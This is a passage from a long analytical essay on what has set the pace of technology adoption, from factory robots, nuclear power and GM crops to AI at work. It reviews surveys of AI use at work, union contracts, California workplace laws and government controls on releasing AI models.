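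The union did strike, stopping work for 60 hours in July and August, including its first full-day walkout in ten years. Industry estimates put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales. Robots were only one issue. Herald Economy (2026), a Korean business newspaper, lists disputes over basic pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers.

On August 31, 61.55 percent of those voting approved a deal. Hyundai agreed to raise pay and hire 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. It will also raise the retirement age, but only if the law changes. According to Prokerala (2026), the company announced that both sides considered artificial intelligence and robotics essential to its survival, and that they would "transparently share information on new projects" and respond jointly to changes in the industry. None of the reported terms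 bans Atlas or gives the union a veto over it.

The Korean reporters Kwon and Hwang (2026) describe the deal as close to a trade between the speed of the factory's transformation and job security. Hyundai's concession was modest. The 500 new hires equal little more than 1 percent of the union's 39,638 members, and if more than 500 workers retire over the same period, the workforce will still shrink. The union also has no say in Georgia, where Atlas is due to start. It will negotiate again in 2027, before those robots arrive, and it may ask for more once it can see what they do.

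The evidence so far suggests that the firms buying robots set the pace of adoption, and that the supply of workers did much to determine when they wanted robots. Japanese firms were ahead before their government offered leases, General Motors' own decisions raised and then lowered American demand, and China was the largest market before its national plans. Governments had more influence over who built the robots than over how quickly firms adopted them. Unions mostly bargained over what happened to the workers robots replaced, and the best studies found little sign that this slowed adoption. These conclusions are least certain for China, where most of the world's new robots now go, because large local subsidies coincided with rapidly rising wages and their effects are hard to separate.

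## Deliberate restraint, and whether history carries over to AI

Electric motors, tractors, containers and robots all came into wide use, which limits what their histories can show about AI. They can show how far people changed the speed and terms of technologies that survived, but not how often a technology failed to survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred profitable technologies met serious opposition in the last century, and that the opposition stopped thirty of them for good. A historian who picks four cases from the technologies people still use will choose from the other seventy, and may conclude that opposition never stops anything. She would conclude the same if the number were five or sixty.

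People who think nobody can slow AI often cite historical cases chosen in this way. Starting in 2022, a few researchers worried about advanced AI began collecting cases that suggested otherwise.

### Collecting the paths not taken

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that people who feared AI might kill everyone had mostly dismissed slowing it down, partly because they saw technology as a path the world must follow. She listed valuable technologies that safety or ethical worries had held back, including nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food, human cloning and much medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Useful technologies can also take a long time to develop when nobody opposes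 them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people assume. She also criticised the habit of treating a delay as worthless because it can't last forever.

Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger then studied three cases in more detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (here, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. AI Impacts' longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, separates these three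 cases from others that the group considers plausible but has not investigated, such as GM crops and human genetic engineering.

AI Impacts' main reason for doubting its own cases is that it's hard to say who would have collected the money. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no company had much reason to pay for it. By contrast, the factory owner who bought motors and the California grower who bought a cotton picker kept much of the gain. The restraint in AI Impacts' cases may therefore reflect weak temptation.

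*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, is a broader survey. Its examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. Maas thinks we underestimate restraint because histories say little about weapons that were never built, and because people tend to assume that abandoned technologies would never have worked.

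That assumption is sometimes right, though. Maas lists the electric car of the 1900s as a technology held back by local culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, but its heavy batteries and short range are a simpler explanation. His list and Grace's also have the opposite flaw to the four transitions, since they include technologies because somebody held them back. We can't work out how often restraint works from either kind of list.

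Estimating how often restraint succeeds requires a set of attempts chosen without regard to how they ended. Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to such a set. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states began or considered, and nine states have the weapons today, so roughly three quarters of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. That is a much higher share than someone who thinks technology is inevitable would predict. But several of the states that stopped could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, some had barely begun, and whenever a state stopped, other countries still had the weapon.

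### Nuclear power

An American utility needs a federal licence to build a reactor, which gave opponents of nuclear power an official place to object that opponents of the tractor never had. AI Impacts dates the resistance from 1964, when a California utility gave up its planned reactor at Bodega Bay after a local campaign. For a few more years reactors got cheaper in the way that most new technologies do,

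$$C(Q)=C_1\,Q^{-a}$$

where *C* is the cost per kilowatt, *Q* is the total capacity that firms have built so far, *C*₁ is the cost when *Q* is 1, and *a* fixes how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of capacity cuts the cost by the same percentage. If that saving were 20 percent (an invented figure), three doublings would cut the cost by almost half, but a country that stopped after one would still pay four fifths of the original cost.

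Around 1970, regulation and public opposition began to raise the cost of building nuclear reactors, and utilities built fewer of them. This restraint on deployment also slowed the technology's development, because engineers learned less about building reactors cheaply and safely. Reactors therefore stayed expensive and attracted fewer buyers.

AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight multiplied the construction cost of American nuclear plants by ten, which probably overstates its effect. Interest rates were high in the 1970s, which hurt projects that took a decade to build, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. American utilities ordered no new plants for about thirty years after 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have started the decline.

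Accidents had a clearer effect in Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its reactors. In 2010 the German government extended the lives of its reactors, which was expected to earn their owners billions in profit. It reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. Both countries could still import electricity from France, which kept its reactors.

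Heninger's cases also suggest why regulators held firm when so much money was at stake. Regulators are blamed for approving a reactor that later fails, but rarely criticized for refusing one that would have run safely.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

GM crops met stronger resistance in Europe than nuclear power did, even though they had caused no accident. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. American soybeans that included GM varieties began arriving later that year. The following February, researchers announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither the mad cow scandal nor the cloning involved GM crops, but both made Europeans less willing to trust experts on food and genes.

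Environmental groups, farmers and consumer organisations campaigned against the crops, and in 1998 and 1999 supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand foods. The European Union (EU) already required approval for each new crop. In June 1999 five member states said they would block further approvals until stricter rules were in place, and the EU approved no new GM product from October 1998 until May 2004.

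The supermarkets were a chokepoint because a few chains sold much of Europe's food. They had little to lose by dropping GM ingredients, since GM crops made farming cheaper but gave shoppers no benefit they could taste. In 2023 European farmers still grew only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, on about 0.05 percent of the world's GM cropland. The campaign did much less to keep GM crops out of the European food chain, because Europe went on importing millions of tonnes of GM soybeans a year to feed its animals.

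### Human cloning

Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts to clone an adult sheep. Within weeks of the announcement, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and in 2001 Britain made it a crime. No treaty followed, only a non-binding United Nations declaration in 2005, and the US Congress debated a ban several times but never passed one. Yet nobody has produced a cloned child that other scientists could confirm, even though Chinese researchers cloned two monkeys in 2018.

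Grace counts the avoidance of human cloning as restraint without explicit coordination between countries. She says the same of genetic changes to humans, and points out that China imprisoned a scientist who had edited babies' genes. She suggests that such techniques would make a country more competitive, but that is doubtful for cloning, since a cloned child would take two decades to reach the workforce and might have no special talent. Fertility clinics also already gave most would-be parents an alternative. The case shows that disapproval and scattered national laws can hold back a technology for decades when the benefit is small and failure would mean a dead or disabled child.

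### What the transitions lacked

| Technology | Who had to permit it | Harm the public could see | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | National safety regulators | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Utilities, but much of the benefit was cleaner air for everyone |
| GM crops in Europe | EU governments acting together | None from the crops | Seed companies and farmers, hardly any shoppers |
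| Human cloning | Medical regulators, or nobody where the law banned it | Failed animal clones | A few would-be parents |

In all three cases, someone could refuse permission before anyone used the technology. Few organisations could develop it, too: only a handful of companies could design a reactor or a GM seed, and few laboratories could clone a mammal. By contrast, farmers and car makers didn't need a licence to use tractors or robots. Containers came closest to needing permission, because American regulators controlled freight rates and who could own a shipping line. The main losers from the four transitions were workers, breeders and old ports, and the buyers of the machines seldom shared their losses.

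Three cases are too few to show which feature mattered most. They do show that opposition can succeed without a disaster, as it did with GM crops, and against firms with billions at stake, as it did with nuclear power in Germany. A licence requirement isn't enough to restrain a technology, because aircraft and medicines also need approval, and they spread around the world.

AI shares only some of these features. Maas says that past restraint often involved long development without profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, or public aversion, and he finds these missing or weaker for AI. In the forum discussion *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a commenter argues that politicians give up more by restraining AI than they did by restraining reactors, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

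AI Impacts adds two differences between nuclear technology and AI. An inspector can see early on that someone is building a reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Nuclear risk also grows roughly with the number of plants, whereas one very powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restraint that worked only as often as it has for nuclear weapons programmes would not be enough. Grace's partial answer is that a system likely to destroy its makers has no commercial value to them, so nobody would build it except by mistake. But builders may be wrong about which systems are that dangerous.

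### Pretexts and costs

A safety campaign can also serve someone's commercial interest. Edison used the real dangers of alternating current against a competitor. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came to support international limits in the 1980s once it expected to profit from substitutes. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported GM crops, complained that Europe's freeze on approvals was an illegal trade barrier. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but did not rule on whether the crops were safe. A danger can be real even when someone profits from the campaign against it, but the success of a safety measure may depend on whether a powerful firm stands to gain. That makes DuPont's support a weak precedent for limits that would leave every leading AI developer worse off.

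Some restraint was also harmful in itself. AI Impacts estimates that resistance to nuclear power costs some countries $1–10 billion and causes 1,000–10,000 deaths there each year. It also estimates that not running early infection trials for covid vaccines led to 100,000 to a million deaths, though its other account gives only "many thousands". The higher estimate looks doubtful because factories could not make enough doses in the first months after approval, so earlier approval would have helped less than the time gained suggests.

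Restraint can also block safety research. Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, and their opposition prevents the small experiments that might show whether it is. A rule against releasing AI models could have a similar effect if it also prevented researchers from studying how the models fail.

### The case for slow diffusion

The other half of the argument from history is about whether AI resembles the technologies that did spread. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly whatever anyone does, and a looser group of sceptics. They think the two sides disagree mainly about the history and future of technological change, and less about the systems themselves.

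Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for continuity in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect the effects to arrive gradually even if capabilities advance quickly, because benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it.

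In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan divided AI's path from research to widespread use into four stages and described what slows each one. Researchers crowd around the same few ideas. Developers struggle to turn a capable model into a reliable product. Early users need time to learn, and are careful where mistakes are dangerous. Finally, organisations, laws and norms have to adapt. His example of this was the electrification of factories. He concluded that the transformation will take decades.

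Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, reached a similar view from the history of economic competition between states. He compared two explanations of why some countries pulled ahead in three industrial revolutions. The first is that they dominated new industries. The second is that they spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, which takes a long time and depends on how many people a country trains to use it. In his most telling example, Japan led in making key information technologies, but computers spread faster through the American economy. Ding's cases show that institutions affect who gains most when a technology spreads slowly, but they don't show that a technology which needs little training must also spread slowly.

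### No old plant to scrap

According to the AI company Anthropic (2025), AI has been adopted unusually fast partly because it runs on digital equipment that people already have, and they can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. An office with computers and an internet connection therefore doesn't face the obstacle that working steam engines posed in American factories. It is more like the Japanese weaving sheds that had no engines to scrap.

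Renting software also weakens the factory owner's reason to wait for a better model. A firm that pays for AI by the month can start today and switch next year, losing only what it spent on training and on fitting the model into its work.

But firms still have to reorganise to get the full benefit, as they did with electric motors and robots. An employee can switch from a search engine to a chatbot without any such change, but an insurer has to reorganise before software agents can handle its claims. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply concedes that AI faces more barriers where it needs robots or rebuilt factories.

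### Counting users and watching the boldest

Anthropic also compares how AI took two years to reach a level of use that the internet reached in about five, and how electricity took more than thirty years to reach farms after it reached cities. The farm comparison is misleading because it measures how slowly utilities built rural lines, not how slowly people took up electricity.

The comparison with the internet is fairer, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that it confuses deployment with diffusion. Developers can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, yet almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. A survey that counts everyone who has tried AI doesn't measure how much it has changed the way they work. Similarly, early counts of factory motors included many that still turned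 old shafts, and counts of farms with tractors included some that kept their horses.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think hours of use measure importance. An official could ask a chatbot for a tariff formula in one sitting and change world trade. The group also argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the cautious hospitals and courts that Narayanan and Kapoor studied. Doctors and lawyers were already consulting chatbots, often without waiting for their employers to decide.

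The earlier cases support this argument only where those who hold back lose business to those who adopt. Tilbury lost ships to Felixstowe while it refused containers, but Western growers' early adoption of the cotton picker did not make the machine profitable in the Southeast's small, wet fields. A law firm that can lose clients to an AI-using rival is more like Tilbury, while a public hospital with a fixed catchment is more like a Southeastern cotton farm, unless its doctors use AI anyway.

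### When the technology can remove the obstacle

The AI Futures Project's main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor has no close parallel in the four cases. In its 2025 reply, the project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. AI companies would adopt each new model first, because they are skilled, lightly regulated and already use their own products. The resulting systems would help overcome the remaining barriers, including bureaucratic ones. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles lie outside AI systems, so better technical design can't overcome them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

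Some of the old obstacles were problems of knowledge. Toolmakers had to redesign lathes for electric motors, and International Harvester spent two decades developing a cotton picker. A system that could do an engineer's work might have shortened these delays greatly. Other obstacles were matters of consent, such as the dockers' contracts and the regulator's refusal to let railways cut container rates, and a better container design would not have changed anyone's mind. Unlike a container, AI could draft the legal challenge or write the campaign, but the people with authority could still refuse. Physical obstacles, such as a steam engine with years of life left or the wait for the next cotton harvest, fall between these two kinds.

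A related dispute, raised in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is whether AI must learn from use in the real world. Narayanan says that models have exhausted what the internet can teach them and must now learn by doing, which took decades for self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took decades because AI needed so much data, and that this need can fall.

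The most important difference for safety is that AI developers are also adopters. International Harvester made tractors but did not depend on them to design new ones. When an AI company uses a new model for its own research, it is deploying that model, even if no customer has bought access. Insurers, unions and hospital boards can slow the spread of AI through the economy without affecting this internal use. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the economy will change slowly, they could be wrong that concerned people have plenty of time to act.

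### Evidence that would decide it

Expert forecasts won't settle the dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap looks like a prediction of slow diffusion, but Sarma and colleagues also treat it as a sign of how much the wording of a question changes the answers.

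They suggest more concrete signs that the slower timelines need revising, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. The evaluator METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and found that the length of task AI agents can complete about half the time doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues write that if that trend held, agents could carry out week-long pieces of larger projects by the late 2020s. More recent data showed signs of a faster trend, which would bring the date forward to late 2026 or early 2027, though agents would still fail at these tasks about half the time.

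It is harder to judge how close AI is to improving itself. The AI Futures Project thinks this could begin as early as 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to it. A measured speed-up in a company's progress, after allowing for the extra computing power it bought, would be stronger evidence than either forecast.

Outside the AI companies, the best test would compare similar organisations that work under different rules. If institutions set the pace, strictly regulated hospitals should adopt the same model more slowly than lightly regulated ones, and the gap should persist as models improve. If capable AI spreads despite institutions, the gap should narrow with each new model, even where nobody has relaxed the rules. Researchers would have to measure which tasks people had stopped doing themselves, because counting users would not distinguish the two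 explanations.

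## Who sets the pace of AI adoption at work, 2022 to 2026

People who say AI is moving fast may mean that developers are improving their models quickly, that they are releasing them quickly, or that workplaces are adopting them quickly. Workplace adoption is usually the slowest of the three, and it is also where employers, employees and state legislators have the most say.

### Why surveys disagree

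At the end of 2025, well-designed American surveys estimated AI use at work at 18, 41 or 78 percent. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, traced most of the disagreement to what each survey counts.

| Survey | What it counts | Late 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | 24% (October) |
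| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | 45% (second quarter) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not they do | 78% | No newer figure |

Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 workers each and one insurer with 110. Only the insurer uses AI, and 50 of its workers use it. Then 10 percent of the town's firms use AI, 25 percent of its workers do, and 55 percent work for a firm that does. The United States is a little like this town. According to Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and about 41 percent of these large firms used AI by October 2026. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was between 21 and 24 percent.

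The wording of the question matters almost as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". When it asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the share answering yes rose from about 10 to 17 percent, though firms' use of AI can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks. Several early papers had taken the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly, so that evidence was partly a result of the question's wording. The new question may still miss some use. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) calculates that the same ratio would have put the American share at 34 percent in early 2025. The European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

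The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order by President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". More businesses then answered that they did not know whether they used it, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). About one in ten had already given that answer a year earlier. Any jump or dip in the late 2026 figures may therefore come from the new name.

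Only about 10 percent of the businesses the Census Bureau contacts reply, so its results could be off if AI users are more or less willing to answer than other businesses. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) points out that venture capital firms publish the two most cited commercial surveys of which AI companies large businesses buy from. One firm has invested in Anthropic and the other in OpenAI, and each firm's results are more favorable to the company it invested in than the other firm's are.

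These counts don't show how much work AI does. In November 2025, only 12 percent of American workers had used generative AI every day they worked in the previous week, under a third of those who used it at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found from Census data that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it.

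### How AI compares at the same age

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compared AI with older technologies by counting years from each one's first usable product. They started the count for AI at GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019.

| Technology | First usable product | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Niagara power line, 1896 | Share of factory power | 10% after eight years |
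| Computers | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | Workers using one at work | 25% after seven years, 46% after sixteen |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | Workers using it at work | 42% after six years |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | Workers using it for their job | 45% after seven years |

Measured from these starting dates, AI has spread much faster than the computer and about as fast as the internet. The dates are debatable. Few workers had any use for GPT-2, and counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would put AI at 45 percent adoption in three and a half years. Computers also look faster if counted from the IBM PC of 1981, reaching 25 percent in three years. AI spread faster than computers either way.

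The electricity figure is not really comparable with the AI figure. Motors had driven some factory machinery since about 1883, so starting in 1896 leaves out thirteen years of slow growth. More importantly, the share of factory power measures how much work the motors did, while the AI figure counts anyone who uses a chatbot for an occasional email. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a forty-hour week. By that measure, AI at work looks closer to the electric motor around 1900.

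American payrolls also suggest that workplaces have changed gradually. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a 50 percent gain in AI's efficiency would cut paid hours by 4.6 percent if it reached workplaces all at once, but never by more than about a quarter of a percent if it spread over seven years. Payrolls show no sudden drop up to early 2026, which rules out the all-at-once case. The data can't distinguish the gradual case from AI having had no effect on payrolls.

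### What slows an employer down

The same model gives a simple rule for when a firm hands a task to AI. It does so when

$$\frac{p\,k}{\gamma}+w\,v\;\le\;w$$

Here *w* is the cost of an hour's work, *p* is the price of computing, *k* is the amount of computing the task needs, including failed attempts, and *γ* is the AI's efficiency. A person needs an hour to do the task, and *v* is the fraction of an hour a person spends checking and correcting the AI's result.

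Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour and the computing for an hour's work costs $4. If checking takes a quarter of an hour, the job costs $14 with AI. But if a doctor must check nearly everything herself, *v* might be 0.95, and the job would cost $42 with AI. Even if computing were free, the hospital would save only $2. Cheaper models do little for tasks like this, while a model that needs less checking, or a law that changes who must check, could make a large difference.

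Legal liability affects adoption mainly through *v*. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. A company that must pay for such mistakes has to check more answers or accept the losses, and either raises the cost of using AI.

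The rule leaves out the fixed cost of integration. If connecting AI to a firm's records costs $50,000 and each task saves $26, the firm needs about 1,900 tasks to break even. A large insurer might handle that many in a morning, and a small broker in several years. This helps explain why large firms lead. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on data from the business version of ChatGPT, found that early adopters had also already invested more in their organisation and other intangible assets, which gave them some of the complementary investment in advance.

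The state of a company's records often makes AI hard to adopt. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied how businesses used Anthropic's Claude models through their own software. Businesses delegated a task to Claude in 77 percent of cases, compared with about half of conversations on Claude's website. For complex tasks, the model needed a lot of background information, which some companies could supply only after a costly overhaul of their data.

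Appel and colleagues also found that businesses were not very sensitive to price, and used Claude most for some of the more expensive tasks. This suggests a modest tax on AI would not slow these users much. But the data cover only businesses that had already decided to pay, and a tax might put off others. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found slow but accelerating adoption at large listed companies outside the technology sector, and argued that many uses must wait until models accurate enough to replace a worker's output become cheaper.

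Regulation has not kept AI out of regulated sectors. At the end of 2025, about 30 percent of financial firms used AI, compared with 18 percent of all firms. In the autumn of 2026, the share in health care and social assistance was 27.6 percent, three percentage points above the average, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the Census figures. Rules may still be slowing the use of AI in the decisions that regulators care about, such as diagnoses and loans. These surveys would not show it, because a clinic that uses AI only to write its newsletter counts as a user.

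### What hurries an employer up

An employer may adopt AI before it is sure of the benefit because it fears that a rival will do so first. Take two translation agencies, again with invented numbers. Each does 100 jobs, charging $100 and spending $70 on each, so it earns $3,000. AI cuts the cost per job to $50. If only one agency adopts it and lowers its price to $85, it wins 150 of the 200 jobs and earns $5,250, while the other earns $1,500. If both adopt it and compete the price down to $70, customers pay less but each agency earns only $2,000. Each agency therefore earns more by adopting AI, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if neither adopted it.

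Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives fits this account. About 69 percent of the executives' firms used AI, although nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Firms may also be adopting AI simply because a trial is cheap. Allen notes that senior managers now face pressure to report that they use AI, which could push the figures up.

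New firms add to the pressure because they have no old routines to change. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 percent more new businesses in industries where AI can help with the work of starting one. In the computing era, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of Americans on payrolls by 1998. If AI follows that pattern, some established firms will never adopt it fully, and their competitors will replace them.

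Employees can also start using AI at work without waiting for their employer to decide. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found workers using AI for their tasks in 23 percent of American firms, more than the 18 percent that reported using it in a business function. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found some sectors where many workers reported using generative AI in 2024 but few employers did, so employers in those sectors can hardly be said to set the pace.

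### What unions have won in contracts

Unions have mostly bargained over how employers use AI. The best-known agreements came from Hollywood in 2023, after the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118. Studios may not require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they are given was generated by AI. AI output can't count as a writer's work in deciding credit and pay. Actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves and be paid for them. Video game performers went on strike in July 2024 and won similar terms in 2025, along with the right to suspend their consent during a future strike.

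The studios bargained together, so none could undercut the others by refusing the terms. This removed the pressure that drove the two translation agencies. But the contracts let studios keep using AI for many other purposes, and left open whether they could train it on writers' scripts. American copyright law also gave studios a reason to keep human writers, because the Copyright Office doesn't register work that has no human author. It is hard to say how much more AI writing the studios would have risked without the contract.

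Las Vegas hotel workers took an approach closer to the dockers'. Under their union's 2023 contracts, workers who lost their jobs to technology would get severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service. That adds $20,000 to the cost of replacing a worker with ten years' service. If a machine saves $15,000 a year, the severance might delay its adoption by a little over a year, but it would not stop a hotel that plans to use the machine for ten years.

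*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, reports that other unions have won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so such clauses cover few of them.

### California's workplace laws

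Legislation can reach workers who have no union. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, saying it was too broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). Union leaders then warned him that their support for any presidential campaign he ran would depend on his record on AI. By the end of September 2026 he had signed seven of the nine bills on their list and vetoed two that concerned health care workers (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026).

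The table lists the main laws, with descriptions drawn from California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The last column is a judgement about the laws' likely effect.

| Law | What it requires | Likely effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | A person must corroborate a dismissal or punishment that rests mainly on an automated system | Adds checking |
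| AB 1979 | Licensed professionals, not AI, make clinical decisions | Adds checking |
| SB 951 | Notices of mass layoffs must include information about AI if it caused them | Little |
| AB 1883, AB 1331 | No AI that infers workers' emotions or collects neural data, and no surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Rules out particular uses |
| AB 1609 | Businesses must put a customer through to a person within 15 minutes of a request | Keeps some staff |
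| SB 928, AB 2148 | AI may not replace state university faculty or public school staff | Blocks replacement |

Only the education laws clearly slow the replacement of workers, and they cover public employers that can't move their classrooms out of state. The laws that require human judgement raise *v*, so they will delay AI most where it would otherwise need little checking. SB 947 may change little if managers approve whatever the system recommends, although it requires them to use supporting information. SB 951 applies only when AI wholly or substantially causes the job losses, and an employer can often blame weak sales instead. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

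Some labour advocates want sectoral bargaining, in which workers negotiate terms for a whole industry rather than one employer at a time. Hollywood already has something like it. In the translation example, an industry-wide agreement could stop both agencies from cutting prices at their workers' expense, whereas a contract with one agency would send its customers to the other. Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* proposes sectoral bargaining and a clearer legal right to bargain about AI. The main union-backed bill in Congress, the PRO Act, doesn't include sectoral bargaining, as Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* points out. States have started with ride-hailing drivers, and in August 2026 the Center for American Progress counted Illinois as the third state in two years to give them a new model of collective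 bargaining. Ride-hailing will be a useful test, since driverless taxis compete for the same passengers. No American agreement would cover foreign competitors.

### Why American unions are divided

The unions with the most direct power over AI's growth, and the most to gain from it, represent the electricians, plumbers and carpenters who build the data centres that developers need. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, while other private nonresidential construction shrank by nearly 8 percent in the year to June. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI.

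Even as voters in many places turned against data centres, these unions have lobbied against moratoriums on them. Unions of office workers disagree. After an official of the Virginia electricians defended data centres in the *New York Times*, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union wrote that labour should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. But the president of the American Federation of Teachers, which has a training partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't support a national moratorium.

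Dockers could hold up containers because the workers who would lose their jobs also controlled the quay. With AI, electricians might slow developers more than any workplace contract by refusing to wire data centres, but they would lose their best work to protect other people's jobs. The AFL-CIO has to speak for both the electricians and the workers they would be protecting, and Mills Rodrigo thinks this explains why its leaders have not joined the popular opposition to data centres.

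### Jobs and catastrophe

The Hollywood contracts and the California workplace laws concern pay, jobs, privacy and who makes decisions. None of them limits how capable a model may become or what tests it must pass. A company could train a dangerous model, and use it to design the next one, without breaking any of them. They could slow AI development indirectly by cutting into developers' sales, but only if they spread far beyond one state and a few industries. Rules that keep a person in charge of important decisions could also limit the damage from a faulty system where that person has time to check its work.

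The workers best placed to act on catastrophic risk are the developers' own staff, most of whom have no union. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. Staff with that much power could demand a pause in training, but a pause would put their employer behind its rivals, and many of them own shares in the company.

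## Government and court controls on AI release and use, 2025 to 2026

The workplace contracts and laws described so far could change how employers used AI, but they could not take a model off the market. A government often can, because most leading models run on their developers' own servers, and a developer can cut off every user at once. Nobody could have withdrawn tractors from use that quickly. Open-weight models are the exception. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

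Several controls apply when a company releases or uses an AI model. They differ in who can impose them, how quickly they work and how adopters get around them.

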